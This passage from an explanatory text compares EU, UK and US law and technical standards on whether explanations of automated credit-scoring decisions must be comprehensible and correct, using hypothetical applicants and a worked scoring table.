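In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed much of the EU's AI Act, but not Article 86. For systems like credit scoring, the new date of 2 December 2027 applies only to Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in a different chapter. Article 86 therefore still applies from 2 August 2026, the general date set in the Act's *Article 113*.

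That date may mean little for now, partly because the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. A lender could therefore argue that no credit-scoring system is legally high-risk yet. Ana could answer that Article 86 refers to the list in Annex III, which already exists, and that legislators who rewrote so much of the Act could have postponed Article 86 too. Her argument seems stronger to me, but a court may disagree.

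The Omnibus also exempts operators from the Act for high-risk systems already in service before the relevant rules start, unless the design later changes significantly. Read literally, this exempts every credit-scoring system now in use until someone significantly redesigns it after December 2027. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

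A lender that buys its model may not be able to explain it without the supplier's help. The supplier's duty to make a high-risk system transparent enough for its users has been postponed, so the lender could owe Ana an explanation more than a year before anyone has to give the lender the information she needs.

Article 86 does not expressly require the explanation to be correct. By contrast, when the AI Office, which supervises some AI systems for the European Commission, requests information from a company, the company must give an answer that is "correct and not misleading" or risk a fine. A lender could argue from this difference that applicants are entitled to less than officials are.

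A court would probably reject that argument. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* notes that, according to the Act's preamble, an explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. A false explanation gives them a bad basis for doing so. The Court of Justice has also interpreted "meaningful" information in the GDPR as information about what the company actually did. Metikoš hopes the Court will go further and read Article 86 as requiring interpretable models, but that would be a bold reading of a provision about the "main elements" of a decision.

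The Act also covers only AI systems, and its preamble excludes software that just follows rules written by people. Article 86 would not apply to the lender's refusal of Ana's application if an analyst had set the weights by hand, but it could apply if software had learned the same weights from past loans. The GDPR does not make this distinction.

Member states set the penalties for breaking Article 86, because it is not on the Act's list of breaches with fixed maximum fines. The AI Office can fine any breach, but only in the cases it supervises. According to *AI Act* (Kowalski, 2026), these mainly involve systems built on general-purpose AI models or embedded in very large online platforms. Kowalski also reports that a draft regulation amending the GDPR was still before the European Parliament in August 2026, so the older right could change as well.

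### Consumer credit in the EU

The EU's recast Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, fits Ana's situation most closely. It covers most consumer loans of up to 100,000 euros. If a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess whether Ana can repay, she can ask for human intervention, even if the decision was not fully automated. The lender must then give her a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effects on the decision. She can also give her view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the refusal.

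The lender must also tell a rejected applicant that it used automated processing and that she has a right to a human assessment. Otherwise, Ana might never think to ask for one.

The directive explicitly requires explanations to be comprehensible but only implies that they must be correct. A lender that describes how its automated processing affected a decision is making a claim about what happened, and Elif's lender would be making a false one. The right to a review may help Ana more than the explanation does, because she could tell the reviewer that her bank's website failed. But the reviewer works for the lender, and if he has only the letter, he may defend a reason that the formula never used.

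National laws implement the directive, so supervisors and penalties vary between countries. Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right to an explanation. Borrowers will therefore rely mostly on the directive and the GDPR, while Article 86 should matter more to people rejected by an employer or benefits office that used AI to help decide.

### British rules since February 2026

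Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten the part about automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on this took effect in February 2026, lets organisations make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement in many more situations than before. When they do, they must give the person information about the decision, let her make representations, and enable her to obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

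A duty to provide "information about the decision" requires little more than saying something. A lender could argue that it complies by telling Dev that software refused him. People in Britain also still have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", the phrase that the Court of Justice interpreted in CK's case. British courts may take that judgment into account, but they do not have to follow it.

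The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, goes further in *Explaining Decisions Made with AI* (2020), written with the Alan Turing Institute, a research body. It advises organisations to give people "a truthful and meaningful explanation", so an explanation should be both correct and understandable. Birch's letter to Dev would plainly fall short. The guidance is not binding, and the regulator put it under review after the 2025 Act. Only a breach of the underlying law can lead to a fine, which can reach £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

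### American credit law

American credit law is much more explicit about correctness. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles rejected applicants to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. A lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Under the official commentary, the reasons "must relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

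Regulation B requires lenders to give a correct explanation, but not necessarily a very informative one. A lender that uses a scoring system may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason for its decision. It must name the real factor even if applicants will not see how it relates to credit, such as the age of a car, which is the commentary's example. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

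Elif's letter would break these rules. Whether Ana's letter would also break them depends on whether her postcode was a principal reason, and the commentary describes two acceptable ways to find out. A lender can compare her points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the threshold. The factors on which she falls furthest below the average are the principal reasons. In the figures below, the averages for all applicants are the ones used earlier to illustrate SHAP, and those for borderline applicants are invented.

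| | Income | Missed payments | Postcode | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 16 | −6 | −5 | 5 |
| Average of all applicants | 18 | −3 | −1 | 14 |
| Average of borderline applicants | 13 | −1.5 | −1 | 10.5 |

Ana's largest shortfall compared with all applicants is her postcode, followed by her missed payment. Compared with borderline applicants, she falls short by 4.5 points on her missed payment and four on her postcode, while her income is better than theirs. Her postcode is one of the two largest shortfalls in both comparisons, so an American lender could hardly justify leaving it out of its explanation.

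The commentary also accepts any other method whose results are substantially similar to one of these two. This is the closest any law described here comes to requiring reliability. Shapley values with a suitable reference, as in the Wells Fargo method, might qualify. A method that named Ana's postcode one day and her missed payment the next, for the same decision, probably would not.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers Regulation B, applied these rules to AI in two circulars. In 2022 it told lenders that they could not excuse themselves by saying their algorithms were too complex to explain. It added that lenders using post-hoc explanations must be able to validate the accuracy of those approximations, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. In 2023 it warned lenders not to choose the closest reason on a sample form if that reason did not accurately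 describe the real one.

The bureau has since become much less willing to regulate through guidance, and in May 2025 it withdrew 67 guidance documents at once. It may not press the circulars' view of AI in 2026. But the circulars only interpreted an existing duty. The commentary requires lenders to describe accurately the factors actually considered, whether a formula, a neural network or a loan officer made the decision.

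Applicants can enforce the law themselves by suing for their losses and for punitive damages of up to $10,000 each. Under Regulation B, an inadvertent error in a notice is not a violation if the lender corrects it as soon as possible after discovering it. This seems sensible, because the applicant eventually gets the true reason.

### Technical standards

Standards bodies have separated the qualities of an explanation more cleanly than legislators have. The NIST report by Phillips and colleagues has four principles:

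- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- Meaningful: the intended readers can understand them.
- Explanation accuracy: they correctly reflect why the system produced the output, or how it works.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

Elif's letter gives a reason she understands, but it fails the test of explanation accuracy. This failure is easy to identify when accuracy is listed as a separate requirement. A reader of the AI Act has to infer the same requirement from the word "meaningful".

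The NIST principle about knowledge limits addresses whether a system should be used for a particular case at all, which the laws on explanations leave out. Suppose the lender developed its formula for people with regular wages, and somebody applies who has no income but has just inherited a million euros. She scores 0. The lender could explain that score with perfect accuracy, but nobody should rely on it because the formula wasn't developed for applicants like her. Under the NIST principle, the system should instead indicate that her case is outside its range and leave the decision to a person.

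ISO/IEC TS 6254, a technical specification published by the international standards bodies in 2025, catalogues approaches and methods for making AI systems explainable to different groups of people. It can help a lender choose between methods, but a lender can consult it without showing that any particular letter is true. The same bodies' vocabulary for AI, ISO/IEC 22989, defines explainability in terms of the important factors that influenced a result. A factor with no influence, like Elif's credit history, does not fit this definition, so the definition requires explanations to be correct, although it does not provide a way to test whether they are.

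Following these documents is voluntary, but the EU gives some standards legal weight. Authorities presume that a high-risk AI system meets the AI Act's requirements if it conforms to the matching "harmonised" standards. According to the European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. Such standards concern the design of systems and would not decide what a lender owes Ana under Article 86. But a standard for testing whether explanations are faithful would give suppliers a reason to build systems whose decisions lenders can explain correctly.

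### The requirements compared

In the table, "implied" means that the wording does not mention correctness but would make little sense without it.

| Instrument | Quality demanded | Who checks | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Correct ("actually applied") and comprehensible | Data protection authorities and courts | Fines of up to 20 million euros or 4% of worldwide turnover; compensation |
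| AI Act, Article 86 | Comprehensible; correctness implied | National authorities, and the AI Office for some systems | National penalties, or fines by the AI Office |
| Consumer Credit Directive | Comprehensible; correctness implied | The lender's own staff on review, then national supervisors and courts | National penalties |
| UK data protection law | Information about the decision, and meaningful information about its logic | The data protection regulator and courts | Fines of up to 17.5 million pounds or 4% of worldwide turnover; compensation |
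| UK regulator's guidance | Truthful and meaningful | Nobody directly | None of its own |
| US Regulation B | Correct and specific, with similar results from different methods | Federal regulators and courts | Damages, including up to $10,000 in punitive damages for an individual |
| NIST's four principles | Correct, comprehensible and within the system's limits | Whoever adopts them | None |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | No fixed quality; describes methods | Whoever adopts it | None |
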